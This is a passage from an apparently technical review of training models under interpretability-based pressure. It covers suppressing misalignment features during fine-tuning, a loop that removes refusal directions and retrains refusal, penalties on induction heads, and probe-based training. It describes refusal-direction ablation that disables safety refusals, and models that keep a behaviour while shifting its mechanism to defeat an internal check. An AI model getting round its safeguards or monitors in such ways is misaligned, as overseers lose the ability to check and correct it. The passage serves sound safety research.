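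Fel and colleagues' analysis would predict relocation here, since all the models share a base. The search also favours latents that can induce misalignment in the original model, so the replacements were probably available before training began. Different runs could still end up using different replacements.

### Other ways of suppressing the same features

The response to pressure also depends on how a developer applies it. Before training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad advice, Nadaf looked for a "persona subspace", a small group of directions in the model's activations. Nadaf showed the model identical answers after a system prompt that described the speaker as either reckless or cautious, and compared the activations. Nadaf then removed this subspace from the activations at every step of training on the bad advice. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing a random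 subspace of the same size left them at 27.5 per cent.

The model did not become misaligned in another way in these runs, but it also failed to learn the narrow task. The rate at which it gave the bad advice it was trained on fell from 90 per cent to zero. Nadaf warns that the measurements of misalignment and task learning aren't independent, since both come from the same alignment scores. Still, giving reckless advice on one subject may depend on the reckless persona, in which case developers could not remove the persona without losing the task.

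Drake and Eberstadt saw the opposite result when they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on bad medical advice. They steered its activations away from the misalignment direction during training and switched the steering off for testing. Misaligned answers rose from about 24 to 50 per cent, averaged over three seeds, with an increase in all three. Steering in random directions left the rate at or below its usual level.

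The likely reason is that the model learned to compensate for the steering. Suppose fitting the medical data requires a projection of 3 along the misalignment direction, and the steering subtracts 4. Training then has to raise the model's own contribution to 7, and all 7 remain when the steering stops. In this case, the mechanism stays in the same direction and becomes stronger.

Yet removing the misalignment direction during training did help in a 32-billion-parameter model trained on insecure code with LoRA. Drake and Eberstadt found that 1.6 per cent of answers were misaligned, compared with 4.4 per cent when they removed a random direction. They did only one training run per condition, and their experiment differed from the medical one in model size, data, training method and type of intervention, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered. Nadaf suggests that the type of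 intervention is important, because removing a direction sets the projection to zero, whereas subtracting a fixed amount can push it below zero, which training can then counteract.

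## Refusal rebuilt after its directions are removed

Ustaomeroglu and Qu blocked features to stop a bad behaviour from forming, but with longer training it formed by another route. Coalson and Hong (2026) use the same tendency as a defence in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*. To keep a chat model refusing harmful requests, they remove the direction its refusal depends on, train it to refuse without that direction, and repeat this ten times.

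The name comes from engineering, where a lock fails closed if it stays shut in a power cut and fails open if it unlocks. Coalson and Hong argue that refusal in current chat models fails open, because a model that loses one internal feature often stops refusing.

### How far refusal depends on one direction

Arditi and colleagues found a direction that controls refusal in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Coalson and Hong repeated the test on four models. Before ablation, these four models answered at most 2.5 per cent of harmful requests. Ablating the direction raised this to between 60 and 92 per cent.

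Other directions can control refusal too. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent to search for directions that induce refusal when added and disable it when ablated. In Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, they found groups of up to five such directions at right angles to each other. Combinations of these directions with positive weights also controlled refusal.

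Directions at right angles can still belong to one mechanism. When Wollschläger and colleagues ablated one of two such directions in Gemma 2 2B, the other became weaker in later layers. They proposed a stricter test, *representational independence*, which requires that ablating either direction leave the activations as closely aligned with the other as before, at every layer. Several directions nearly met this standard and still affected refusal. But the search used the same target answers for all of them, which may have limited how different the mechanisms could be.

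In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared directions for eleven kinds of refusal, such as declining to help with a crime and declining because a question is incomplete. In Gemma-2-9B, the typical cosine between two of them was 0.4 to 0.6. Yet steering along any of them made the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless, in much the same proportion for each direction. The wording of the refusals differed. The directions appear to be different mixtures of a shared core of SAE latents, plus some specialized ones, so two quite different directions can still act through much the same features.

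The number of directions that matter also varies by model. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) reports that ablating one direction was enough to suppress refusal in Gemma. In Qwen, the refusal rate was 92 per cent with one direction ablated and 6 per cent with ten. In Llama, it was 66 per cent with ten and 10 per cent with twenty. These ablations covered a limited band of layers, which may be why they needed more directions than Arditi and colleagues did. *Minionese* (2026) found that, in three models, the separation between harmful and harmless prompts fell steeply after the first direction.

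*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) reports that newer models do not consistently depend less on refusal directions. But ordinary training can reduce the dependence. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes fine-tuning Mistral-7B on a series of tasks while replaying earlier examples. Ablating the model's own refusal direction eliminated 42 per cent of its refusals before this training and 19 per cent afterwards, although the fine-tuned model refused more often overall.

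Having several directions does not by itself make refusal robust. If each direction is a necessary step in a single mechanism, removing any one of them disables refusal. Coalson and Hong want separate mechanisms that can each produce refusal without the others.

### The training loop

Each round has three steps.

1. **Find a direction.** Coalson and Hong start from the difference of means and improve it with Wollschläger and colleagues' gradient search.
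2. **Remove it, along with all the earlier ones.** They do this at every layer and every token whenever the model processes a harmful training prompt.
3. **Train the model to refuse anyway.** The next round starts from the resulting model.

The second step needs some care because the directions **r**₁, …, **r**ₖ need not be at right angles. Subtracting the projection onto each in turn could leave part of the signal behind. Coalson and Hong therefore compute a matrix Q whose columns are at right angles, have length one and span the same space, and replace each activation **h** with

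**h**′ = **h** − QQᵀ**h**.

For instance, if **r**₁ = (1, 0, 0) and **r**₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), they span the first two coordinates, so removing their span turns (5, 3, 2) into (0, 0, 2).

The first loss applies to harmful prompts x paired with refusals y, with this removal in place:

L_safe = −Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎; directions removed).

It is low when the model gives each token of the refusal a high probability. The second loss applies to harmless prompts, without the removal:

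L_util = Σₜ KL( p_θ₀(· | x, y₍<ₜ₎) ‖ p_θ(· | x, y₍<ₜ₎) ).

KL measures how far the new model's predictions have moved from those of the original model, θ₀. Training minimizes L_safe + λL_util, with λ = 1. Without L_util, a model could keep L_safe low by refusing everything.

The training set has 5,000 harmful prompts and 4,700 harmless ones, 200 of which sound dangerous. For most models, the original model writes all the answers, so that training doesn't also teach another model's style.

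Neither loss penalizes activations along the old directions on harmful prompts. Anything the model writes along them is removed before it can affect the answer, so L_safe doesn't train the model to strengthen or weaken that signal. The old mechanism can therefore stay in place while the model learns another. In *BLOCK-EM*, by contrast, the penalty acted on the blocked latents' activations.

### Ten directions in Llama3-8B

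Coalson and Hong examined Llama3-8B most closely. They also trained a control version in which each round removed only the latest direction, so the model could still use the earlier ones.

| Test on the finished model | All directions so far removed in training | Only the latest removed |
|---|---|---|
| Directions that push compliance with harmless requests below 80% when added | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
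| Directions that push it below 10% | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Harmful requests answered with all ten ablated | 1% | 97% |

Behaviour changed little on ordinary prompts. The finished model answered none of the plain harmful requests, down from 2.5 per cent, and its average score on general tests fell from 61.2 to 61.0 per cent. It complied with 92 per cent of harmless requests that sound dangerous, down from 98 per cent. Across five models and six kinds of adversarial prompt, the average rate of harmful answers fell from about 28 to 1.6 per cent.

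The control shows why adding directions is a poor test of independence. Both versions have five directions that can noticeably induce refusal, but ablating all ten together nearly eliminates refusal in the control. The control's refusal therefore depends on the space those directions span, while the main version can refuse without that space. Both versions went through repeated rounds of search and training, so the difference comes from preventing the main version from using the old directions.

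In the tenth round, the model practises refusing with all ten directions removed, so if the finished model comes from that round, the 1 per cent is mainly evidence that this training carried over to new prompts. The result shows that refusal has a route outside the ten directions, but not that the ten are independent mechanisms. There could be only two routes, one outside the ten directions and one that all ten feed into. To test whether, say, the third direction is a mechanism of its own, a researcher would have to disable every other route and see whether the model still refused. Wollschläger and colleagues' test of representational independence would also help.

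In a separate test, Coalson and Hong ablated a single refusal direction found by gradient search. The finished Llama3-8B then answered 17 per cent of harmful requests, far more than it did after they ablated all ten training directions. At least part of the remaining refusal therefore seems to depend on a direction that the loop had not removed. In the same test, the finished Gemma2-2B and Gemma2-9B answered 1.5 per cent and zero per cent of harmful requests, respectively.

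On harmful prompts, the finished Llama model's activations still align weakly with the first five directions. The average cosines are 0.07 to 0.08, compared with at most 0.03 on harmless prompts and about 0.016 expected by chance. If a developer had defined good refusal as a strong signal along the first direction, because ablating that direction disabled refusal in the original model, the finished model might still pass the check. But ablating the direction no longer disables refusal, and the check would not reveal that the causal evidence behind it no longer applies.

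### Why are directions six to ten so quiet?

Directions six to ten have an average cosine similarity near zero with the finished model's activations, even on harmful prompts. Coalson and Hong think later rounds probably pushed refusal into other forms, such as nonlinear operations, that a search for single directions can't capture.

For example, a model could encode harmfulness nonlinearly in two activations, each +1 or −1, that have the same sign on harmful prompts and opposite signs on harmless ones. If each activation averages zero on both kinds of prompt, no weighted sum of the two separates the groups, but their product does. Fel and colleagues' image model retained information about the background in a similar form.

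The quiet directions could also appear because the search stopped finding good directions. The search selects for a direction whose ablation disables refusal in the intact model, but a model with working backups may not have one. In later rounds, the search would then return the best of a set of poor candidates while refusal continued along some other direction.

Another possibility is that direction six mostly overlaps with earlier directions. The loop accepts a new direction of length one if the part outside the span of the earlier ones is longer than 0.00001, so a near-copy of an old direction can pass. Coalson and Hong subtract each direction's overlap with earlier ones before measuring the cosines. If little of direction six is left, what remains may have nothing to do with refusal.

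The reported cosine is a mean over all layers, so it could also hide a signal in a single layer. A cosine of 0.5 in one of Llama's 32 layers would add only 0.016 to that mean.

According to an appendix, eight of the ten directions were significantly more active on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. Even if those eight include all of the first five, at least three of the last five must show a difference, though it may be very small.

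They could also be backups that become active only when needed. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, 2025) identified 110 SAE latents that refusal in Llama-3.1-8B seemed to depend on, but 77 of them were inactive on prompts where they were supposed to matter. Ablating only the active latents was much less effective than ablating all 110, and it caused 74 per cent of the inactive ones to switch on.

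Nearly all of these latents did so at the marker that opens the text. A language model of this kind processes tokens from left to right, so its activations at the first token can't contain information about the request that follows. The latents may therefore be reacting to the ablation itself rather than recognizing harm after another detector has failed. Still, amplifying the corresponding latents in Gemma made the model describe meditation as harmful or refuse to discuss it, so some of them can influence refusal.

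Several experiments could separate these explanations.

- **Ablate the first five directions and measure the last five again.** If they become active on harmful prompts but not on harmless ones, they are probably backups. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) offers a related method for SAE latents, which looks for safety features that are inactive on a prompt but could matter if they were active.
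- **Search again with all ten directions already removed.** The search should look for one or more further directions whose ablation then stops refusal. If a few are enough, the remaining mechanism is still linear and the original search missed it.
- **Compare linear and nonlinear probes on what is left.** If only the nonlinear probe can predict refusal, the information has probably changed form.

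Researchers would also need a causal test to support a probe result, because over 4,000 dimensions remain after the removal and some probably carry information about harm that the model never uses to refuse. To establish nonlinear refusal, they would have to change the quantity the nonlinear probe measures, leave the rest of the activations as unchanged as possible, and show that the model stops refusing.

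Prakash and colleagues give a reason to take the nonlinear possibility seriously. They ranked latents in two ways, by the weights of a linear probe and by a model that included interactions between pairs of latents. Ablating the latents chosen by the linear probe disabled refusal on far fewer prompts than ablating those chosen by the interaction model. But they tested an ordinary chat model, so the interactions did not arise from Coalson and Hong's training.

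### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training teaches a model to behave well despite small changes to its hidden activations, which an optimizer selects to make the model behave as badly as possible. The method doesn't specify a direction that refusal must avoid. One might expect refusal to spread out under this training, since a signal in many places is harder to disrupt.

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite in Llama 2 7B. The researchers paired harmful instructions with harmless ones, subtracted the activations, and measured how much of the variation in these differences lay along the top two directions. The share was about 74 per cent after latent adversarial training, compared with 54 per cent in the ordinary chat model and 49 per cent after a related method that disturbs only the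 input embeddings, the numbers that represent each token before the first layer.

In all three versions, the most effective refusal direction came from layer 14. The direction from the latent adversarial model worked better on the other two models than their own directions did. Its refusal mechanism therefore looks more like a sharpened version of the old one than a new one.

After its own refusal direction was ablated, the latent adversarial model still refused 17 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 20 per cent for the ordinary model. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this is weak evidence that concentrating refusal made it more fragile. The model trained with disturbed embeddings was clearly more robust, refusing 38 per cent.

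Coalson and Hong's appendix shows that the effect depends on the model. They ablated a difference-of-means direction in four models, with and without latent adversarial training:

| Model | Harmful requests answered, original model | After latent adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 66.5% | 7% |
| Llama3-8B | 92% | 51.5% |
| Gemma2-2B | 91% | 56.5% |
| Gemma2-9B | 60% | 0% |

The Llama2-7B row seems to conflict with the result from Abbas and colleagues, whose model lost most of its refusals. But Abbas and colleagues counted refusals, while Coalson and Hong counted harmful answers, and a garbled reply counts as neither a refusal nor a harmful answer. The training also differed, since Coalson and Hong aimed the disturbances at particular harmful behaviours.

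Young's review of earlier work also describes a 7-billion-parameter model in which adversarial safety training moved refusal to an earlier layer without spreading it over more dimensions. Training of this general kind has therefore left refusal in place in one model and moved it in another, so a developer could not predict the new mechanism from the name of the method.

### Would a second run build the same sequence?

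Coalson and Hong extended the analysis of individual directions to two more models.

| Number of directions, out of ten, that | Llama3-8B | Gemma2-2B | Gemma2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| push compliance with harmless requests below 80% when added | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| push it below 50% | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| push it below 10% | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| are significantly more active on harmful prompts | 8 | 8 | 7 |

The counts are similar, so the procedure seems to have a similar effect in all three models. But they don't show that the models built the same mechanisms, or in the same order. Coalson and Hong don't report comparing the directions across models or repeating the procedure on one model. Behaviour also changed more in Gemma2-9B than in the other two. Its compliance with harmless requests that sound dangerous fell from 100 to 76 per cent.

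Other studies have the same gap. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) notes that earlier researchers had compared refusal mechanisms within a single training run, or between models of different size, architecture or family, but never between runs of the same data recipe.

Repeating the loop from one base model with different random seeds would be a good test for scatter. The first direction should match across runs, because the search finds it in the base model before any training. Any difference would measure the randomness of the search. The second direction is the earliest that could reveal a difference in what training built. Each later direction depends on the ones before it, so small differences might grow over ten rounds. Fel and colleagues' analysis suggests that models with a common base will reuse the same later layers, which could keep the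 runs similar.

A researcher could compare two runs by measuring how much of each direction from one run lies within the ten-dimensional space spanned by the other run's directions. For a random direction in Llama3-8B's 4,096 dimensions, the expected share of its squared length inside that space is 10/4,096, or about 0.24 per cent. A much higher share would suggest relocation. The researcher should also ablate one run's directions in the other model, because Joad and colleagues' results show that directions that look different can act through shared features.

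The sequence may also depend on the search tool. When Coalson and Hong replaced the gradient search with the difference of means in Gemma2-2B, the model remained robust and complied with harmless requests about as often, but its accuracy on general tests fell by 5.1 percentage points. Two developers could therefore run the same loop with different tools and get similar refusals, yet train their models away from different directions.

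## Language models trained with little incentive to copy

Ustaomeroglu and Qu blocked SAE latents, and Coalson and Hong removed directions. An alignment target could also require that a model have or lack a particular circuit. Researchers have suppressed two such structures while training language models from scratch: the induction circuit, which copies repeated text, and attention heads that link grammatically related words. Neither has much to do with safety, but both are easy to measure, and researchers had connected each to an important ability.

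### The induction circuit, step by step

Suppose a model has read the tokens "Marie Curie met Pierre . Marie" and must predict the next one. The induction circuit works in three steps.

1. A *previous-token head* in an early layer copies information about each token to the position after it. The activations at "Curie" now record that "Marie" came just before.
2. At the second "Marie", an *induction head* in a later layer looks for positions that record a preceding "Marie". It finds "Curie" and attends to it.
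3. The induction head raises the model's score for the token it attends to, so "Curie" becomes a more likely continuation.

The circuit needs at least two layers because the induction head uses the previous-token head's output. The circuit works for any tokens, so researchers test for it with a repeated sequence of random tokens. A head's *prefix-matching score* is its average attention, on such a sequence, to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence. The score measures only step 2, so a head can score highly without copying.

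*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that these heads might account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text, such as worked examples in a prompt, to predict later text. It also suggested that a looser version of the circuit, which matches similar tokens as well as identical ones, could handle more abstract tasks.

Olsson and colleagues had fairly good evidence linking induction heads to in-context learning. The heads formed early in training, just as in-context learning improved sharply. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement moved too. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning. The researchers called the evidence causal for small models and mainly correlational for large ones. They measured in-context learning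 by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. That measure can't distinguish a model that repeats a name from one that works out a task from examples.

### Skipping the tokens that copying could predict

To separate the two, *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) used a training method called HAPAX, named after *hapax legomenon*, a word that occurs only once. HAPAX leaves a token out of the loss if the same token has followed the same predecessor earlier in the text. If "Curie" comes next in the example above, it stays in the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict it there.

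Şahin and colleagues trained two models with 1 billion parameters on 41.7 billion tokens, one normally and one with HAPAX, which skipped 31.7 per cent of the tokens.

HAPAX removes a reason to build the induction circuit but doesn't penalize the circuit itself, because no term in the loss measures the model's activations. It still discourages copying to some extent, because the loss only counts positions where the current and next tokens form a new pair. At those positions, predicting a token that followed the current one earlier is always wrong.

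Şahin and colleagues tested copying by giving the models 25 random tokens, repeating them, and asking for the last one. At the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy was 66 per cent lower than the ordinary model's, in relative terms. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 attention heads reached a prefix-matching score above 80 per cent at some point in training, compared with only one in the HAPAX model.

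Some heads in the HAPAX model still attended to the earlier match but lowered the model's score for the token to be copied. Six of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores did this, compared with two in the ordinary model. This makes sense if finding the old continuation helps the model rule it out. A check based on attention alone would count these heads as partial evidence of a copying circuit, even though they make copying less likely.

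Skipping nearly a third of the tokens could have harmed copying simply by reducing the amount of training, so Şahin and colleagues trained a control model that skipped the same number of tokens, chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, the control repeated random tokens with 93.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 93.7 per cent for the ordinary model and 13.3 per cent for the HAPAX model. They stopped training the control at that point, about a quarter of the way through the main run.

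### Tasks that need a new answer

Şahin and colleagues then tested the models on 34 tasks that call for more than copying. Each prompt had five examples. A shortened prompt might read "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", with "Cairo" as the right continuation.

Some tasks have so few possible answers that the right one often appears among the examples. Şahin and colleagues therefore repeated every test using only examples whose answers differed from the correct one.

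| Accuracy (%) by task group | Ordinary model | HAPAX model | Ordinary model, answer kept out of examples | HAPAX model, answer kept out of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and capitals (8 tasks) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Factual knowledge (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Classifying passages (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
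| All 34 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

The ordinary model evidently got some of its answers by copying. Its accuracy at naming a musician's instrument, a task with only four possible answers, fell from 23.9 per cent to zero when the right answer was missing from the examples.

Keeping the answer out creates the opposite bias, however. The examples then contain only wrong answers, which helps a model trained to avoid repeating itself, as the HAPAX model is. Its accuracy at judging whether a text was positive or negative rose from 17.4 to 36.8 per cent when the right answer was left out of the examples. So its lead of 22.1 to 15.1 per cent probably overstates its advantage.

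The fairest comparison comes from translation and word-form tasks, where scores hardly depend on which examples the prompt contains. The HAPAX model did better on both. It put verbs into the past tense correctly 78 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for the ordinary model. Both models are weak at many of these tasks, especially translation, but the HAPAX model could clearly still learn from examples despite the loss of most copying.

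The HAPAX model largely lost the ability to pick an answer out of the prompt. When asked for the first of three listed words, it was right 19 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for the ordinary model. It was also much worse at predicting ordinary text, which contains a lot of repetition.

A stricter version of HAPAX also skipped tokens that nearly repeat earlier ones, such as "National" with and without a space in front. This removed 52.5 per cent of tokens from the loss and lowered accuracy on random repetition by 89 per cent. Average accuracy on the 34 tasks dropped to 10.9 per cent, or 12.8 per cent with the answer kept out. Reduced copying or the removal of so much training signal could explain this drop. The random control can't distinguish between these explanations, because it skipped only 31.7 per cent of tokens.

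The main results come from one random seed. Two more seeds, run on different hardware and at a different numerical precision, showed similar trends. Eight and nine heads passed the 80 per cent mark in the two ordinary models, compared with one and two in the HAPAX models. Results from a pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters were also consistent, with the HAPAX model scoring 25.2 per cent on the 34 tasks and the ordinary one 23.0 per cent.

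### Did the ability ever depend on the circuit?

The evidence from HAPAX suggests that learning from examples had mostly relied on something other than the lost mechanism all along. This explanation is simpler than one in which the model built a new mechanism for the same behaviour.

Both models developed function-vector heads, attention heads whose output represents the task that the examples demonstrate, such as naming a country's capital. Ablating these heads reduced accuracy on the 34 tasks more than ablating the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores. Earlier researchers had found the same in ordinary models. The two models also acquired the ability at about the same point in training.

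The link Olsson and colleagues found between induction heads and in-context learning seems to depend a lot on how they measured in-context learning. They used the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. By that measure, the ordinary model improved suddenly during training, while the HAPAX model got worse. But when Şahin and colleagues computed the difference only at positions where copying couldn't give the right answer, the sudden improvement vanished and the two models were statistically indistinguishable.

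HAPAX therefore shows that a circuit can be largely missing while an ability once attributed to it remains. It also shows that the two models shared another mechanism, which counts in favour of universality rather than scatter.

One result suggests that HAPAX training somewhat changed how the model reaches its answers. Ablating the two strongest previous-token heads brought the ordinary model's accuracy close to zero. The HAPAX model's accuracy fell less, so it seems to rely on more components. Two models can therefore both have function-vector heads but differ in what those heads depend on.

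The shared seed makes it harder to compare where the heads are located across models. Şahin and colleagues took the layer 4 output of the partly trained ordinary model, which by then had a previous-token head, and inserted it into the same model at its random starting weights. The highest prefix-matching score among the untrained heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The heads that responded most were among the top five in the finished ordinary model, and two of the HAPAX model's top three also responded. Some heads apparently had a bias towards matching before training, and other starting weights would favour other heads.

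### Penalizing attention between related words

Other researchers have applied pressure to attention directly. In an early example, *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues trained BERT, a model that fills in missing words. BERT normally develops attention heads that link grammatically related words. In "she feeds hungry birds", one head might link "hungry" to "birds" and another "feeds" to "birds".

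Chen and colleagues added this penalty to the training loss:

λ Σ γ(xᵢ, xⱼ), summed over all grammatically linked pairs of words.

Here γ is the largest attention weight that any head places between the two words, added up over both directions. Because it takes the maximum over all heads, the model gains nothing by moving a link from one head to another. A negative λ rewards the links instead. The results after 300,000 steps, averaged over three seeds, were:

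| Model | Loss (lower is better) | General language tasks | Grammar test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.55 | 74% | 75% |
| Links suppressed | 1.76 | 73% | 62% |
| Links rewarded | 2.17 | 63% | 77% |

The grammar test measures how often the model prefers a sentence like "These patients do respect themselves" to the same sentence with an error, so guessing scores 50 per cent. Suppression lowered the grammar score, though the standard errors are about 5 points. Suppression hardly affected performance on general language tasks.

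The penalized model seems to have relied more on distant context in place of the links. Early in training, it learned faster than the ordinary model to use long stretches of text, and its attention depended less on how close two words were. Relying on distant context supported most tasks, but in grammar it apparently couldn't fully make up for the missing links.

The effect also depended on how long the penalty lasted. Suppressing the links for only the first 3,000 steps made them form faster afterwards and slightly improved the model at 100,000 steps. When Chen and colleagues kept the penalty on much longer, the usual sudden growth in the links never came, even after they removed it. A developer could therefore apply a penalty temporarily and still end up with a different mechanism.

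Grammar seems to have depended on these links much more than learning from examples depended on induction heads. Yet Chen and colleagues found no correlation between link strength and grammar scores among 25 ordinary BERT models trained from different seeds. Measuring the links would therefore not have helped to rank those models, even though suppressing the links did damage. Perhaps a model needs only a certain minimum strength. The penalty may also have blocked other useful exchanges of information between related words, a kind of side effect that Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

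### Penalizing induction heads

Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, reused this penalty in GPT-2 models with only two layers. Grammar scores fell again, and fell further under the stronger penalty. They also trained separate models with a penalty on induction heads:

λ Σ α(xᵢ, xⱼ), summed over the pairs that an induction head would link,

where α is the attention weight from the current token to the one that followed its earlier occurrence. They computed this on random sequences repeated many times. Prefix-matching scores stayed near zero throughout training, and the models made less use of earlier context, by a measure close to that of Olsson and colleagues.

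Aoyama and Wilcox studied why language models, as training goes on, become worse at predicting how long people spend reading each word. The penalized models lost some abilities, but suppressing the grammatical links usually improved the match to human reading times. Suppressing induction heads had mixed effects.

The low prefix-matching scores are weaker evidence than they appear, because the penalty and the test both used repeated random tokens. Before choosing HAPAX, Şahin and colleagues tried a similar penalty that added the average prefix-matching score of all heads to the loss. When they computed it on random sequences, the model learned to avoid the pattern there but kept matching and copying in natural text. The weaker use of earlier context in Aoyama and Wilcox's models suggests a real loss, but that measure mostly reflects copying and doesn't show that the models became worse at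 learning a task from examples.

Şahin and colleagues then computed their penalty on the training text itself. Prefix-matching scores now fell on both natural and random text, yet the model could still repeat random sequences. At the second "Marie" in the earlier example, an ordinary induction head attends to "Curie", but the penalized model attended one position further along, to "met". Presumably an earlier head had copied information about "Curie" to that position, so the model could still retrieve it.

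This is a clear example of a model keeping a behaviour but changing the mechanism to satisfy an internal check. A shift of one position was enough to defeat the score, which measured only one position. Copying survived at both reported penalty strengths. The new attention patterns were not compared across seeds, so it isn't known whether this was relocation or scatter.

Resetting induction heads during training didn't eliminate them either. In a 160-million-parameter model, Şahin and colleagues reset any head to random weights once its prefix-matching score passed 0.3. The model ended up with about three times as many induction heads as an ordinary one. It kept forming new ones as long as copying helped it predict the training text.

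### Steering circuits through the training data

HAPAX uses a fixed rule to decide which tokens count. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, choose them using measurements of the model's internals. They ask how each part of a trained model would respond if a given token counted slightly more in training, and collect the answers in a matrix χ. If dh is a small change in the weights given to the training data, and dμ is the resulting change in the internal measurements, then

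dμ = χ dh.

To produce a desired internal change dμ, they solve for the change in the data, dh = χ⁺ dμ, where χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of χ. This is the smallest data change that should have the intended effect.

Wang and Murfet tested this on a two-layer model with 3 million parameters. One pattern in χ picked out tokens that continue a repeated sequence, and they retrained the model with those tokens given zero, one, two or four times their usual weight, using four seeds at each setting. With a weight of zero, induction heads hardly formed. With a weight of four, they formed earlier, and models often had three instead of the usual one or two. A weight of zero gave the worst predictions of the original text, but doubling or quadrupling the weight also made predictions worse. Wang and Murfet didn't test whether these models could learn tasks from examples.

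Their other experiment bears more directly on whether models end up sharing a mechanism. Small transformers learned to classify strings of brackets as properly nested or not. The training data left out strings like "())(", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in an invalid order, so a model could get every training example right by either checking the nesting or counting the brackets. On the omitted strings, a model that checks nesting scores close to 100 per cent, while one that counts scores close to zero.

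Wang and Murfet trained 100 models on the original data and 100 on each of two altered versions. Both algorithms give the right answer on every example in all three datasets. One altered version added many strings that would be valid without the two extra closing brackets at the end. The other added strings with nearly equal numbers of opening and closing brackets.

| Training data | Average accuracy on the omitted strings | Chance that two models share an algorithm |
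|---|---|---|
| Original | 31% | 57% |
| More strings that are almost nested | 0.4% | 99% |
| More strings with almost equal counts | 50% | 50% |

The last column is a rough calculation that applies the toy model's formula for agreement and assumes every model follows one of the two algorithms perfectly.

The same kind of pressure can make models more alike or less alike, depending on which algorithm it favours. Most models already counted, and the almost-nested strings pushed the rest to count too. The almost-equal strings moved models towards the less common algorithm and left them evenly split between the two. Wang and Murfet had expected the almost-equal strings to work by making counting harder to learn, but their measurements suggested that the strings had made checking the nesting easier instead, so even here the internal effect was hard to predict.

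### Strong induction heads that matter less

If a developer decided in advance to test whether models can learn from examples by looking for an induction circuit, the HAPAX model would fail despite having the ability. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (Sabry and Belz, 2025) found that a model could also pass such a check without having the ability.

They trained models with up to 1 billion parameters on natural text mixed with short copying exercises that each repeated a sequence of 20 random tokens. They added exercises often at first and gradually phased them out. Total computation was the same as for models trained on natural text alone. The exercises reliably strengthened induction heads, but they didn't consistently improve learning from examples. Standard benchmark scores barely changed, and among the largest models, the one trained only on natural text did best on simple tasks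 such as capitalizing a word.

Sabry and Belz then removed the top 2 per cent of induction heads in each layer. In-context learning worsened most in the models that had not been trained on the exercises. Those models had weaker induction heads but relied on them more, whereas training on the exercises seems to have produced many heads that could replace one another.

A developer who selected models for strong induction heads might therefore choose the ones that depend on them least.

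## Probe scores used as a training signal

A probe is convenient to train against because it turns thousands of activations into a single score. In two experiments, researchers used these scores to make one model less toxic and another less prone to hallucination, and the probes still largely worked afterwards. But the training put only weak or indirect pressure on the models' internals, and a working probe is weaker evidence about mechanisms than it may seem.

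### Two ways to train on a toxicity probe

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) had Gemma-3-1B, a small model with no safety training, reply to toxic comments from online discussions. A text classifier labelled the replies as toxic or not. Wehner and Fritz fitted linear probes to these labels, using 500 replies per probe and the average layer-20 activation over each reply. They then trained the model on the probes' scores in two ways.

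**A gradient penalty.** They trained the model to imitate toxic comments and added a frozen probe's estimate of toxicity to the loss:

L = L_LM + λ·p(**h**), where p(**h**) = σ(**w**·**h** + b).

L_LM is the usual loss for predicting text, **h** is the average activation, and σ turns the probe's score into a probability. The gradient of the penalty with respect to **h** is λp(1 − p)**w**, so training pushes the activations in the direction opposite to the probe's. The push is strongest at p = 0.5 and weakens as the probe's estimate falls, to about a twenty-fifth of its maximum at p = 0.01.

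**Ranking.** The untrained model wrote five replies to each comment, and the probe's scores picked out the least toxic reply, y⁺, and the most toxic, y⁻. Wehner and Fritz then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour one answer over another. For a prompt x, the loss is

−log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)] ),

where π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability under the original model, and β is a constant. This loss contains neither **w** nor any activation. The probe only determines which reply counts as better, and it does so before training starts, from the original model's activations.

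When probe scores are used as a penalty, a model can lower its loss by changing its activations while writing the same text, but this has no benefit when the scores are used for ranking.

### Results with ranked replies

For comparison, Wehner and Fritz also trained a model on pairs ranked by the text classifier. They tested each finished model with refit probes and with held-out probes, which they had fitted on the original model but not used in training. Before training, 23 per cent of replies were toxic.

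| Replies ranked by | Toxic replies after training | AUC of held-out probes | AUC of refit probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
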